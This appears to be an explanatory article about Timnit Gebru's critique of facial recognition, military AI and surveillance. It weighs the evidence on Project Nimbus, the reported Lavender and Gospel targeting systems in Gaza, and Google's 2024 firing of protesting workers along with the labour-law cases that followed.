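# Timnit Gebru on military AI, surveillance and tech worker protest

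## Gebru's background and her case against facial recognition

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who opposes the sale of artificial intelligence (AI) to armies, police forces and border agencies. She objects partly because the software can be faulty. She also believes these systems give institutions more power over people who have little, and that even a system that made no mistakes could do this.

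### From Apple to DAIR

Gebru, the daughter of Eritrean parents, spent her childhood in Ethiopia until war broke out between Ethiopia and Eritrea in 1998 and forced her to flee. She obtained refugee status, went to high school near Boston and studied at Stanford. She worked as an engineer at Apple and later took a doctorate at Stanford's computer vision lab. Computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images, includes facial recognition. These biographical details come from Simon & Schuster's page for her memoir, *Deep Unlearning*, due on 16 February 2027. In the Associated Press interview *Ex-Google AI skeptic Timnit Gebru starts anew* (2022), she recalled that for much of her life she had seen no connection between engineering and wars or labour issues.

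After a research post at Microsoft, she joined Google, where she co-led the Ethical AI team with its founder, Margaret Mitchell. Her two years there ended over "Stochastic Parrots", a paper she had written with the linguist Emily Bender and others. "Stochastic Parrots" warned about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce likely sequences of words.

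Gebru told MIT Technology Review on 14 December 2020 that a Google vice-president, Megan Kacholia, had ordered her to retract the paper in a meeting shortly before Thanksgiving. Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page response to whatever feedback she could gather, and asked for a conversation. Kacholia replied by asking her to confirm that she had either retracted the paper or removed the authors' names from it. On 2 December Google forced her out and cut off her corporate account. She learned this from her direct reports.

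Google told employees that Gebru had resigned, according to One News Page's *Google AI researcher's exit sparks ethics, bias concerns*, while Gebru announced on Twitter that the company had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google Research, attributed the dispute to the paper itself in an email, saying it had gaps and missed some of the literature. Gebru replied that it had 128 citations and that the authors had sent it to many of the people they cited. By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a petition calling the affair research censorship.

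Gebru concluded from this that she could not do such work inside a company like Google, as she explained in the Ford Foundation's *Making AI systems more just with Hilary Pennington and Dr. Timnit Gebru*. She founded the independent Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which she still directs. "Distributed" means that its researchers stay in their own communities around the world instead of moving to Silicon Valley. In September 2026 she became one of four winners of the Right Livelihood Award, an international prize. Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) credits her with "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence".

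### What *Gender Shades* measured

Gebru's public standing on surveillance began with *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a study of error rates in three commercial products that label a photographed face male or female. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Her co-author, Joy Buolamwini, was then at the MIT Media Lab.

The two researchers first had to build a test set. In two existing collections of faces, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so a product could fail on dark-skinned faces and still score well. They gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, countries they chose for skin type and for the number of women in parliament. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. Types I to III counted as lighter and types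 IV to VI as darker.

| System | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A vendor might advertise the figures in the first column, but they don't show that the errors fell disproportionately on darker-skinned women, who made up 21.3% of the test set but accounted for at least 61% of each product's errors.

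Picture quality could have explained the pattern, since the European parliaments tended to publish sharper portraits with less variation in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analyzed the South African portraits separately, because these had comparable resolution and the widest range of skin types. The pattern held, and every South African face that Microsoft's product got wrong was that of a darker-skinned woman.

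The study tested how well the products classified gender from a photograph of a face. It did not test whether they could match a face to a name in a database, the kind of facial recognition that matters most to police. Buolamwini and Gebru were open about this and left identification to future work, but public discussion of their result often confused the two tasks, and Amazon relied on the difference in its defence the following year.

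### The Rekognition letter

Amazon sold a service called Rekognition, which could describe and match faces. Police departments in Florida and Washington had used it, and Amazon had reportedly offered it to the US Department of Homeland Security for identifying immigrants, according to VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition*. Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of Toronto, extended the earlier audit to Rekognition and found an error rate of 31% for darker-skinned women.

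Matt Wood, an executive in Amazon's cloud division, called the research misleading. His objections appear in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition*. He wrote that facial analysis, which labels a face, and facial recognition, which matches one, are separate tools, so poor results from the first could not be used to judge the second. He added that the findings did not fit Amazon's own extensive testing. The company later said that it had updated the product and found no gap in errors by race or gender, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *A.I. experts question Amazon's facial recognition technology*.

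An open letter in spring 2019 defended the audit against criticism from Amazon's executives and asked the company to stop selling Rekognition to law enforcement, arguing that no law or required standard ensured that its use respected civil liberties. In *Race and Gender*, a chapter for an Oxford handbook, Gebru (2019) writes that she and Mitchell drafted the letter. Bloomberg's *Amazon Schooled on AI Facial Technology By Turing Award Winner* counted 26 signatories at publication, including Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist in Amazon's cloud division. The number later reached 78. Some signatories worked for Amazon's competitors, including Google, which gave Amazon's defenders an easy objection but does not affect the audit's results.

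Wood was right that a product can guess gender badly and still match faces well. But there were other grounds for doubting the matching. *Gender Shades* had already cited 2012 research in which face recognition systems of the kind that US police used were less accurate for women, Black people and those aged 18 to 30. Amazon was also asking the public to accept its own tests of the product, when no regulator required any.

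In June 2020 IBM said it would give up facial recognition, and Microsoft and Amazon suspended police use of theirs, at least until Congress passed a national law, as Science Friday reported. The year before, San Francisco had barred its police and other city agencies from using the technology. These steps did not affect most of the market. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 24 agencies in 2020 and 2021 and found that 18 used facial recognition, for purposes that included criminal investigation and surveillance.

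### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

Facial recognition software became more accurate after *Gender Shades*. Microsoft and IBM released new versions within six months. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition needs auditing and ethics standards to be safe* reports Raji saying that by 2020 some systems had reduced or practically eliminated their demographic gaps. Gebru did not soften her position. By then she had moved to an objection that better accuracy would not resolve.

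Gebru makes her case against facial recognition most clearly in *A case for banning facial recognition* (Ovide, 2020), a New York Times newsletter published while she was still at Google. She said that "even perfect facial recognition can be misused" and gave the example of Baltimore, where police identified people protesting over the death of Freddie Gray by linking images of them to social media profiles. In such cases, an accurate match is what harms protesters who don't want the police to know their names. Gebru called this an "imbalance of power" and said that a completely accurate system could still harm certain groups.

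She had been working towards this in the handbook chapter, which discusses a case where the software did fail. A Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, and the site's automatic translation turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew. Israeli authorities arrested him and released him only after checking the original. Gebru identifies two causes. Translation tools worked best between English and other Western languages, because those were the languages researchers cared about, and Israeli authorities were already watching Palestinians' posts. A translation from French into English can be just as wrong without anyone going to jail. Improving the translation software would not end the surveillance.

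Gebru's reasoning is roughly that the harm a tool does depends on how often it errs, who holds it, whom they point it at and whether those people can object. Equal accuracy across groups addresses only the errors. Arguments about military contracts follow the same reasoning, with an army in place of a police force. One such contract is Project Nimbus, under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government.

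DAIR's early work shows that her objection to facial recognition does not extend to all computer vision. Raesetje Sefala, a DAIR researcher who grew up in a South African township, led a project that uses computer vision to trace township boundaries in satellite images. An army would also be interested in software that picks out settlements, but this project's results are meant for township residents, as evidence of how their neighbourhoods compare with the suburbs that apartheid planners marked out.

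The argument is weak in that almost any police power can be misused. Police misuse search warrants and fingerprint files, and few people want to abolish either. To justify a ban, Gebru must also show that police use the tool on some groups more than others and that nothing effective restrains them. *Gender Shades* cites evidence for the first, an investigation of 100 US police departments which found that African Americans were more likely than others to be stopped and subjected to face recognition searches. For the second, she pointed to secrecy. She told Ovide that nobody knew how widely police used the software, and in her interview after leaving Google she brought up New Orleans, where police had used the data company Palantir for predictive policing without a vote or any public discussion.

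Supporters of police use point out that investigators use facial recognition to identify victims as well as suspects, and police officials say it helps them catch criminals. In a New York Times opinion article reposted by Almendron, advocates of a ban list this first among the arguments they have to answer. Supporters favor testing the systems, training officers and punishing abuse. *The Impact of Biometric Surveillance on Reducing Violent Crime*, a 2025 article, makes a similar case, reporting that error rates fell between 2017 and 2021 and arguing that public benchmarks can hold vendors to a standard. It also reports that federal agencies had incomplete or outdated records of the commercial systems they used and the training they gave their staff, which casts doubt on whether the safeguards were already in place.

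Ovide suggested to Gebru that an officer or eyewitness looking at surveillance footage can also pick the wrong man. Gebru answered that for many people facial recognition was "way less accurate than humans", citing her own analysis. *Gender Shades* can't support that claim, because it tested neither face matching nor people's skill at it. Her better reply was that officers tend to trust a machine that reports 99% confidence over their own doubts, a habit known as automation bias. A human check on the software may therefore catch fewer errors than one would hope.

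Gebru's position is closer to that of people who want regulated use than the word "ban" suggests. She said that police use of facial recognition "should be banned at the moment" and that she did not know about the future. Someone who wants regulated use but accepts that the regulation does not yet exist could agree with her for now. They would disagree once good rules were in force, because she would still ask who the technology was being used on.

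### From the police to the border, and to the laboratory

In 2022 Gebru told the Associated Press that city bans on police use of facial recognition were wins, but that governments were still using the technologies she had warned about, first in warfare and then to keep out the refugees the warfare had produced. She named the US-Mexico border and said that keeping people out was the "number one" use of the technology. She gave no figures for this claim, which is hard to reconcile with ordinary commercial uses such as unlocking phones. It reads better as a judgement about which uses matter most.

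A study published in Nature in 2025 gives firmer evidence on a related question, how much computer vision research feeds surveillance. According to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin and collaborators at several American institutions took more than 19,000 papers from one long-running conference, dating from 1990 to 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. They analysed some of the documents in detail and used a program to search the rest for surveillance words from a list they had drawn up.

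About 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people, according to ScienceBlog. Reporting on an earlier version of the study, 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* put the share that dealt specifically with human bodies and body parts at 68%, and the share aimed only at non-humans at 1%. The number of papers linked to surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. Microsoft, where Gebru was working when she co-wrote *Gender Shades*, produced more of this research than any other institution, and the United States produced more than any other country. The researchers also noticed a habit of writing "object" for what was often a person.

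These numbers are evidence against the idea that surveillance is a marginal use of the field, but they have limits. A car that detects pedestrians in order to avoid them also extracts data about people, so extracting such data does not always amount to surveillance. The field grew enormously over those decades, so a fivefold rise in the number of papers need not mean a rise in their share. A patent does not show that a technology was deployed. Birhane and her colleagues traced the research through papers and patents, which do not establish who ends up using the tools or whom they use them to watch. Gebru's own argument depends on both.

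## Project Nimbus and AI in the Gaza war

Google and Amazon signed the Project Nimbus contract with the Israeli government in 2021. The customer is publicly known, but outsiders know far less about how the Israeli military uses the service. Gebru and her institute have called on technology companies to stop supplying that military, and the strength of their case depends partly on how much of this use has been documented.

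The war in Gaza began after Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a commentary for the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine, Ben Daniel (2026) writes that Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths there by February 2026, and that Israeli military officials had reportedly accepted a figure of around 70,000 a month earlier.

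### What the companies may not refuse

Under Project Nimbus, Israeli public bodies rent cloud computing (storage and processing power on another company's servers) and AI tools from Google and Amazon, which opened data centres in Israel in 2022 and 2023. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that leaked training materials from 2022 show Israeli ministries, including Defence, could use Google's full range of AI tools, such as face detection, object tracking and "sentiment analysis".

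The contract runs for an initial seven years and is unusual in how little it lets the companies refuse. Breese reports that neither company may shut down its services in Israel or deny them to particular government bodies. In 2021, a Finance Ministry lawyer told reporters that the tender did not allow a company to end the service.

In October 2025, +972, its Hebrew-language partner Local Call and the Guardian published details from leaked Finance Ministry papers, including a final version of the contract. According to the article, which The Wire republished, Google and Amazon may not restrict Israel's use of their products even when that use breaks their terms of service. A company that imposed restrictions would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

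The papers also describe a secret signal for when a foreign court orders Google to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel. Google must then pay Israel a sum in shekels based on the dialling code of the court's country, such as 1,000 for the United States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39). If Google decides the order rules out even this hint, it pays 100,000 shekels. Google said it was "false" to imply that it was involved in anything illegal, and Amazon said it had no process for getting around its confidentiality obligations. Neither company would say whether it had ever used the signal. Israel's Finance Ministry said the suggestion that it makes companies break the law was baseless.

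Microsoft lost the Nimbus tender, so it is not bound by these terms. *The Destruction in Gaza Is What the Future of AI Warfare Looks Like* (Yildirim, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the company cut an Israeli military unit off from some of its services, after an internal review supported parts of a Guardian report that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. If the leaked terms are genuine, Google and Amazon could not do the same without breaching their contract. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Israel planned to move the recordings to Amazon.

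The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes a confidential assessment from early 2021, before Google signed the contract, in which the company predicted it would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use the software. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google hired to vet the deal, recommended withholding AI tools from the Israeli military. Google estimated that its Israeli data centre could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, from private companies as well as the state.

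### Google's defence

Google usually replies that it does not aim Nimbus at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" connected with weapons or intelligence services. It adds that Israeli ministries agree to comply with its terms of service and acceptable use policy.

The second part of this seems to conflict with the documents. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes an Israeli government overview, according to which "adjusted" terms worked out for this contract are "the only terms that shall apply". The Finance Ministry will not release these terms because they are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how far they differ from the public terms, which prohibit uses that can cause death or serious harm.

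The first part may be literally true. According to The Intercept's description of Google's internal papers, Nimbus covers unclassified work for the Defence Ministry and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, while a separate contract code-named "Natrolite" covers classified work. But Google's statement could easily lead readers to conclude, wrongly, that the military is not a customer. The Finance Ministry announced in 2021 that Nimbus would serve "the defense establishment". The Washington Post reported that Google Cloud employees worked directly with the Israeli military to deliver AI tools, according to a summary by Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

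The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024) cites tender documents that list two state-owned arms makers, Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries, among the bodies that must buy any cloud services they want through Nimbus. The documents do not show what either firm bought. Rafael announced in June 2023 that it was moving some "unclassified" work to Amazon, which could be administrative work such as payroll or something more closely related to weapons.

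### Lavender and Gospel

The most serious allegations about AI in this war concern target-generation systems, which propose people or buildings for a military to attack. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings, and Lavender proposes people. Gospel draws on surveillance data, satellite imagery and social networks, and +972 reported that it generates targets "almost automatically", according to The Conversation.

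The account of Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by +972 and Local Call, which cited unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. In the Fortune article *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, Meyer (2024) explains how the officers said the program worked. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from photos, phone data, patterns of communication and social media connections. It then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how many of these characteristics they shared. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list reached 37,000. The training data also included some civil defence workers, which could have taught the program to treat rescue workers' habits as suspicious.

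Officers had reportedly found the system 90% accurate. One of them said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm the target was a man, according to an excerpt published by Longreads (2024).

If 90% of the people on a list of 37,000 were militants, about 3,700 were not. This assumes that "90% accurate" describes the people on the list. The phrase could also mean that the program judged 90% of all Gazans correctly, but with a population of about two million, that would imply some 200,000 errors. At most 37,000 of those could be people wrongly listed, so the rest would have to be militants the program missed, far more than Hamas is thought to have. The first reading is therefore much more plausible. The 3,700 are people wrongly listed, and nobody has published how many of them the army attacked. Both the 37,000 and the 90% figures come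 from officers whose accounts Fortune could not verify.

Misidentification may have caused fewer civilian deaths than the army's tolerance for killing bystanders. The same officers said that the army accepted as many as 15 or 20 bystander deaths for each junior militant, and tended to bomb these men at home, often with unguided bombs. For every ten men on the list, one would be a mistake, while the rule would permit up to 150 to 200 bystander deaths, though the actual number could be far lower. Even if Lavender had never picked the wrong man, the army would still have bombed family homes under the same rule. Gebru had made the same point about facial recognition in 2020.

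The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects the account. It told the Guardian that it does not use any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. In a separate statement that also covered Gospel, the IDF said it was "completely false" that these tools choose targets autonomously or that it uses them for strikes that breach international law.

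Part of this denial answers a claim that +972 did not make. The officers said that humans approved each Lavender target, but too quickly for the approval to mean much. Officers could also have spent only 20 seconds on a target even though a directive required them to examine it independently. The two accounts do contradict each other on whether Lavender scores people, and the army has not released material that would let an outsider decide which is right. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

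The number of targets rose sharply. Ben Daniel, citing an Israeli newspaper, writes that two days into the war the chief of staff told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November 2023, after 35 days, the army said it had attacked 15,000, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014 and at least three times the daily rate. Ben Daniel concludes that killing on this scale would have been impossible without AI. But commanders had also relaxed their rules about whom to strike and how many bystander deaths to accept. These changes would have increased the number of strikes even with older methods, so the target counts alone don't show how much of the rise was due to AI.

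### Did Nimbus run the targeting systems?

The best evidence that the army used commercial clouds in the war is a talk that Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, the commander of its central computing unit, gave at a conference near Tel Aviv on 10 July 2024. +972 and Local Call obtained a recording, and Responsible Statecraft's *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza* reprints their investigation. Dembinsky said that the army's internal cloud, a "weapons platform" with applications for marking bombing targets, became overloaded when the ground invasion began in late October 2023. She said the army then turned to civilian companies, and that their AI was the "most important" advantage. Her slides showed the logos of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but she did not say which services the army had bought.

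Security sources told the reporters that most of the army's wartime purchases from Google and Amazon went through Nimbus. Three sources said that Military Intelligence kept a store of surveillance data on Amazon's cloud, and that officers sometimes consulted it for "supplementary information" before airstrikes, some of which killed many civilians. Sources also called the store's operational value "negligible" compared with that of the army's internal systems. In one case, an officer used the store to find out who was in a building where a senior Hamas member was hiding among hundreds of displaced and sick people. The army called off that attack, partly because it feared for Israel's image.

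None of this shows that Lavender or Gospel ran on Nimbus servers. The army says it did not move its attack systems to the public cloud. Anatoly Kushnir, whose company helps military units move to the cloud, agreed that "the operational side is definitely not there". The reporters could not confirm whether any civilian company had helped to develop Lavender. But Kushnir's colleague Assaf Navot, a former army technology officer, described ways of bringing cloud companies' AI into closed military networks, so a system kept off the public cloud could still contain commercial AI. The claim that Nimbus ran Israel's target-generation systems remains an inference. The link between Amazon's cloud and some airstrikes rests on several unnamed sources, while official documents show that the military is a Nimbus customer.

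Breese also writes that the Defence Ministry has used the Nimbus tools to identify and surveil Palestinians, citing, among other sources, a New York Times article on facial recognition in Gaza. The Google product in that article was Google Photos, a consumer app that a soldier can use without a government contract. The article is therefore evidence that the army used Google software, but much weaker evidence that it used Nimbus.

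The companies could clear up some of this themselves. *Google and Amazon*, a critique of both companies' inaction, argues that "waiting for definitive proof is not responsible risk management" when a supplier has been warned and has not investigated. This is a fair criticism of Google, which had predicted that it would lack visibility. But it supports an investigation, and critics still cannot assume what the missing proof would show.

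### DAIR's statement, claim by claim

DAIR's October 2023 statement *Ceasefire Now!* accuses Israel of genocide and apartheid, calls on AI researchers to oppose both, and asks them to support No Tech for Apartheid, the workers' campaign against Nimbus. It does not mention Hamas or the attack of 7 October. It was published before +972 reported on Lavender or Gospel, so its case does not rest on either system. The wording is the institute's and not necessarily Gebru's own.

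DAIR's central claim about technology is that Gaza and the West Bank have been a "testing ground" for surveillance and weapons that companies then export. DAIR relies on the journalist Antony Loewenstein's book *The Palestine Laboratory*, and names the drone maker Elbit Systems and NSO Group, whose Pegasus spyware has been found on the phones of human rights activists. Colonel Avi Dadon, who ran purchasing for Israel's Defence Ministry until 2023, later said something similar about cloud services. He told +972 that having the army as a customer was one of the best selling points a product could have, and that for the cloud companies "it's a laboratory". His remark is good evidence that use by the Israeli military helps to sell products, but it does not show that anyone fights in order to test them.

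DAIR says that facial recognition restricts Palestinians' movement at checkpoints, and that Smart Shooter "automates killing" by adding AI to automatic weapons. The first claim fits Gebru's earlier argument, since more accurate facial recognition would only tighten control over who may pass. The second needs more support, because AI that helps aim a gun automates killing only if it also decides when to fire, and DAIR does not say whether the AI or a person makes that decision.

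DAIR then lists Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle as partners of the US and Israeli militaries, and says that tech workers' complicity in apartheid and genocide is "well documented". The business relationship is well documented for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Complicity is a further claim, and there is essentially no legal precedent on whether a company becomes complicit by supplying software to a military that commits atrocities. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that a court would ask whether Google knew, or should have known, how its software was being used. Google's 2021 assessment would matter to that question because it warned that the services could be "linked to" human rights violations, including in the West Bank.

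The comparison with South Africa draws on the experience of DAIR's staff, some of whose families lived under apartheid, and on Archbishop Desmond Tutu, who wrote that Israel had created "an apartheid reality". In July 2024 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, advised that Israel's presence in the occupied territories was unlawful. It also found that Israel had breached the treaty article that prohibits racial segregation and apartheid, but did not specify which. Israel rejects the opinion and the use of the term "apartheid".

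Other DAIR staff lost relatives in the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, which DAIR also calls a genocide and in which it says 700,000 to 800,000 people died. In a 2025 interview, Gebru put the number at more than a million. The gap between the two figures shows how rough such estimates are. DAIR cites these experiences as a reason to trust its judgement: "We know fascism and genocide when we see it". The experiences explain why its staff feel strongly and may have noticed early what others missed. But the legal definition of genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, and proving that intent requires evidence about Israel.

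A UN commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. Israel rejected the finding as false. In January 2024, in a case brought by South Africa, the International Court of Justice had ordered Israel to prevent genocidal acts but did not decide whether genocide was taking place. In November 2024 the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals, issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister for alleged war crimes and crimes against humanity. Israel denies the allegations and disputes the court's jurisdiction.

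### What Gebru has said herself

In January 2024, Gebru discussed technology companies' relationship to the Gaza campaign with Paris Marx, host of the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*. The notes to the episode, "AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems", list No Tech for Apartheid and Loewenstein's book among the things she brought up, so she drew on some of the same material as DAIR's statement.

In a later interview with Navaroli (2025), *Through to Thriving*, Gebru said that her engineering classes had treated the military's part in creating computing as a fact and never questioned it. She said students were too busy with technical details to ask what they were building and for whom. In Scientific American's *Timnit Gebru* (2026), she said that the incentives behind American science should be "decoupled from corporations or the military". By that standard, a military contract would be objectionable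 even if the supplier could prove that its servers had never run a targeting system.

### The open letter of November 2023

In mid-November 2023, nearly 200 AI researchers and practitioners signed an open letter that condemned Israel's "latest violence against the Palestinian people" and the use of AI to make killing more efficient. They called for an end to defence contracts with Israel and to technology support for its government. Goldman (2023) reported in *AI community fractured over Israel-Hamas war* that the signatories included Gebru, her DAIR colleague Alex Hanna and her "Stochastic Parrots" co-author Emily Bender.

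Many of the objections from Israeli and Jewish colleagues were about what the letter left out. It mentioned neither the hostages in Gaza nor the Hamas massacre, and Jules Polonetsky, who runs the Future of Privacy Forum, found it "deeply distressing" that it contained no condemnation. Dan Kotliar of the University of Haifa, who supports Palestinian self-determination, went further, accusing the signatories of implicitly supporting Hamas. The omission doesn't prove that they did, but the letter was a moral appeal to a whole profession, and leaving out the victims of 7 October gave colleagues who were grieving for them a good reason not to sign.

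Eran Toch of Tel Aviv University objected to the idea of Israel as the centre of inhuman AI, which he said repeats old antisemitic tropes connecting Jews, technology and oppression. He argued that Israeli technology is no different from what Silicon Valley or London produces. His objection also applies to DAIR's "testing ground" claim if readers take it to mean that Israel is uniquely responsible. Other countries also let arms makers test weapons in war. Yildirim notes that in 2025 Ukraine's military invited foreign companies to try out their weapons on its front lines. However, Ukraine's government agreed to this on its own territory, while Palestinians had no say.

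Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University, argued that AI had probably saved Palestinian lives. He said it helps missiles hit their targets instead of bystanders, and helps the army find legitimate targets and search for hostages. He also argued that intelligence systems that prevent attacks prevent Israel's retaliation. Shira Eisenberg, an AI engineer, cited Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets fired at Israel. The letter's demand to end defence contracts would cover missile interceptors, which hardly make killing more efficient.

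Goldberg described what the technology can do when an army wants to limit civilian deaths. If the officers who spoke to +972 are right, the Israeli army used it to find many more targets, often dropped unguided bombs on them, and accepted high civilian losses for each one. Better aim saves lives only if the number of strikes and the rules for approving them stay roughly the same.

Talia Ringer, an Israeli-American computer scientist whose relatives were among those killed on 7 October, did not find the letter "too objectionable" and shared the concern it expressed about technology in war. Ringer was hurt more by the response of colleagues online, some of whom had denied or celebrated the deaths. Ringer had lost friends over it.

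When VentureBeat asked Gebru for a response, she declined to engage with Goldberg's argument. She said that students, most of them people of colour, were facing constant harassment, and that she would focus on her "support of Palestinians".

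## The 2024 Google firings and protest by tech workers

Workers at Google and Amazon have campaigned against Project Nimbus since the companies won the contract in 2021. Their campaign, No Tech for Apartheid, also involves outside groups. By early 2024 its members at Google had petitioned, asked questions at company meetings and handed out leaflets in the offices, but No Tech for Apartheid (2024) complained that it had not heard from any executive in three years. That April, employees occupied two Google offices, and Google fired dozens of people. Gebru supports the campaign and thinks organised labour is one of the main ways to stop harmful AI.

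### The sit-ins of 16 April

The protests took place in New York, Seattle and Sunnyvale, California, and the sit-ins in New York and Sunnyvale lasted nearly ten hours, according to *Sundar Pichai fires 28 Google workers for staging sit-in protest* (Alba and Love, 2024).

In Sunnyvale, more than a dozen employees went to the sixth-floor office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. He was out, but the door was open, and a small group taped a banner inside his window telling him to drop Nimbus. Legal Newsline, drawing on a later court order, reports that security staff revoked the protesters' access and asked them to move to a common area on the fourth floor. About ten left, while five stayed and read their demands over a livestream. At around 3:30 p.m., security told the five that they were on administrative leave and had to leave by 5:30. They refused again at 7 p.m., and police arrested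 them.

In New York, protesters hung a 15-foot banner reading "No tech for genocide" down an open staircase and played Uno. Zelda Montes, a software engineer at YouTube, which Google owns, described the day in KQED's *Google Worker Says the Company Is 'Silencing Our Voices'*. Security told the group to leave or face arrest, but the police took about eight hours to come, and by then the office was almost empty. The police arrested Montes and three others, who spent about three and a half hours in jail.

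Google fired 28 employees the next evening. *Google Fired Us for Protesting Its Complicity in the War on Gaza* (Khatami, Montes and Sim, 2024), written by three of the fired workers, gives a higher count of 30 in the first round and 20 more the following Monday. It says that Google never gave an accurate total, so the usual figure of about 50 comes from the workers. That figure may include some people who kept their jobs, because the workers' legal complaint covers about 50 people whom Google had either fired or put on leave, according to Claims Journal.

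### What Google and the workers say happened

Google said the protesters had physically impeded other employees' work, kept them out of its facilities and ignored several requests to leave. The email dismissing Montes cited the code of conduct and the policy on "harassment, discrimination and retaliation". The campaign called the firings retaliation for opposing Nimbus and said some of the fired workers had not taken part in the sit-ins.

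One worker told Bloomberg that the protesters obstructed nobody and left as soon as Google asked them to. But the nine people police arrested had stayed for hours after security told them to go. Most employers would discipline someone for that, whatever the cause. The arrests don't explain the other 40 or so firings, whose fairness depends on what each person did.

Employees told Bloomberg that some of those fired had been outside the offices, and that security had scanned only some protesters' badges, which left it unclear how Google had identified the rest. But Google told Fortune that all 28 had been "definitively involved in disruptive activity inside our buildings" and that it had livestream footage and complaints from staff to prove it. *'These mass, illegal firings will not stop us'* (Berger, 2024) reports that Google called claims to the contrary "just nonsense". Google made that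 statement before the second round of firings, in which the workers say it fired bystanders.

Besides an end to Nimbus, the protesters wanted Google to stop the harassment and censorship of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim employees, address what they called a health and safety crisis among staff, and protect workers who spoke out from retaliation and doxxing (publishing someone's personal details to expose them to abuse). These workplace demands became important once the dispute reached the authorities, because US labour law protects protest about working conditions much more clearly than protest about a customer.

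### The labour board and the courts

The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees the right to act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. On 29 April 2024 the fired workers filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the act. They described a "peaceful, non-disruptive protest" directly connected to the terms of their work and wanted their jobs back with back pay, according to Duffy in *Former Google workers fired for protesting Israel deal file complaint*. In May 2026 the NLRB's case page, *Google, LLC* (2024), still listed the charge as open and showed no ruling.

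In an earlier dispute, six current and former employees accused Google of stifling worker organising. The case grew out of possible cloud sales to US immigration authorities. The National Labor Relations Board took Google to trial, but the company settled, as Reuters reported in *Google settles over firing of workers protesting immigration cloud deal* (2022).

A case about Microsoft is the best guide to the board's current thinking. Hossam Nasr, a Microsoft engineer, had helped start No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign against the Israeli military's use of the company's Azure cloud. In October 2024 he and a colleague organised a vigil on Microsoft's campus near Seattle for Palestinians killed in Gaza, after the company had told them to hold it elsewhere. Microsoft fired them both. In July 2026 the board's Division of Advice, which gives legal opinions to its regional offices, concluded that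 the firings were lawful.

*When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest* (2026), a Labor Relations Update commentary by lawyers who represent employers, describes the reasoning. Under a 2024 precedent, the act protects a protest if improving working conditions is even a minor objective. The Microsoft invitation linked only indirectly to a months-old petition that included one demand about employees' safety and free speech. The two workers also argued that the Israeli contracts could damage Microsoft's finances and therefore their own pay, but the Division found that connection too remote.

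Google's protesters are in a better position on this point because their sit-in included demands about their own workplace, but their position is worse if the board gives weight to the hours some of them spent refusing to leave. The memo is legal advice and does not bind the board, but the board's General Counsel has said she will ask the board to overturn the 2024 precedent, which would make the workers' case harder. Redmond (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed the memo as confirmation that employers need not host every political protest by their staff.

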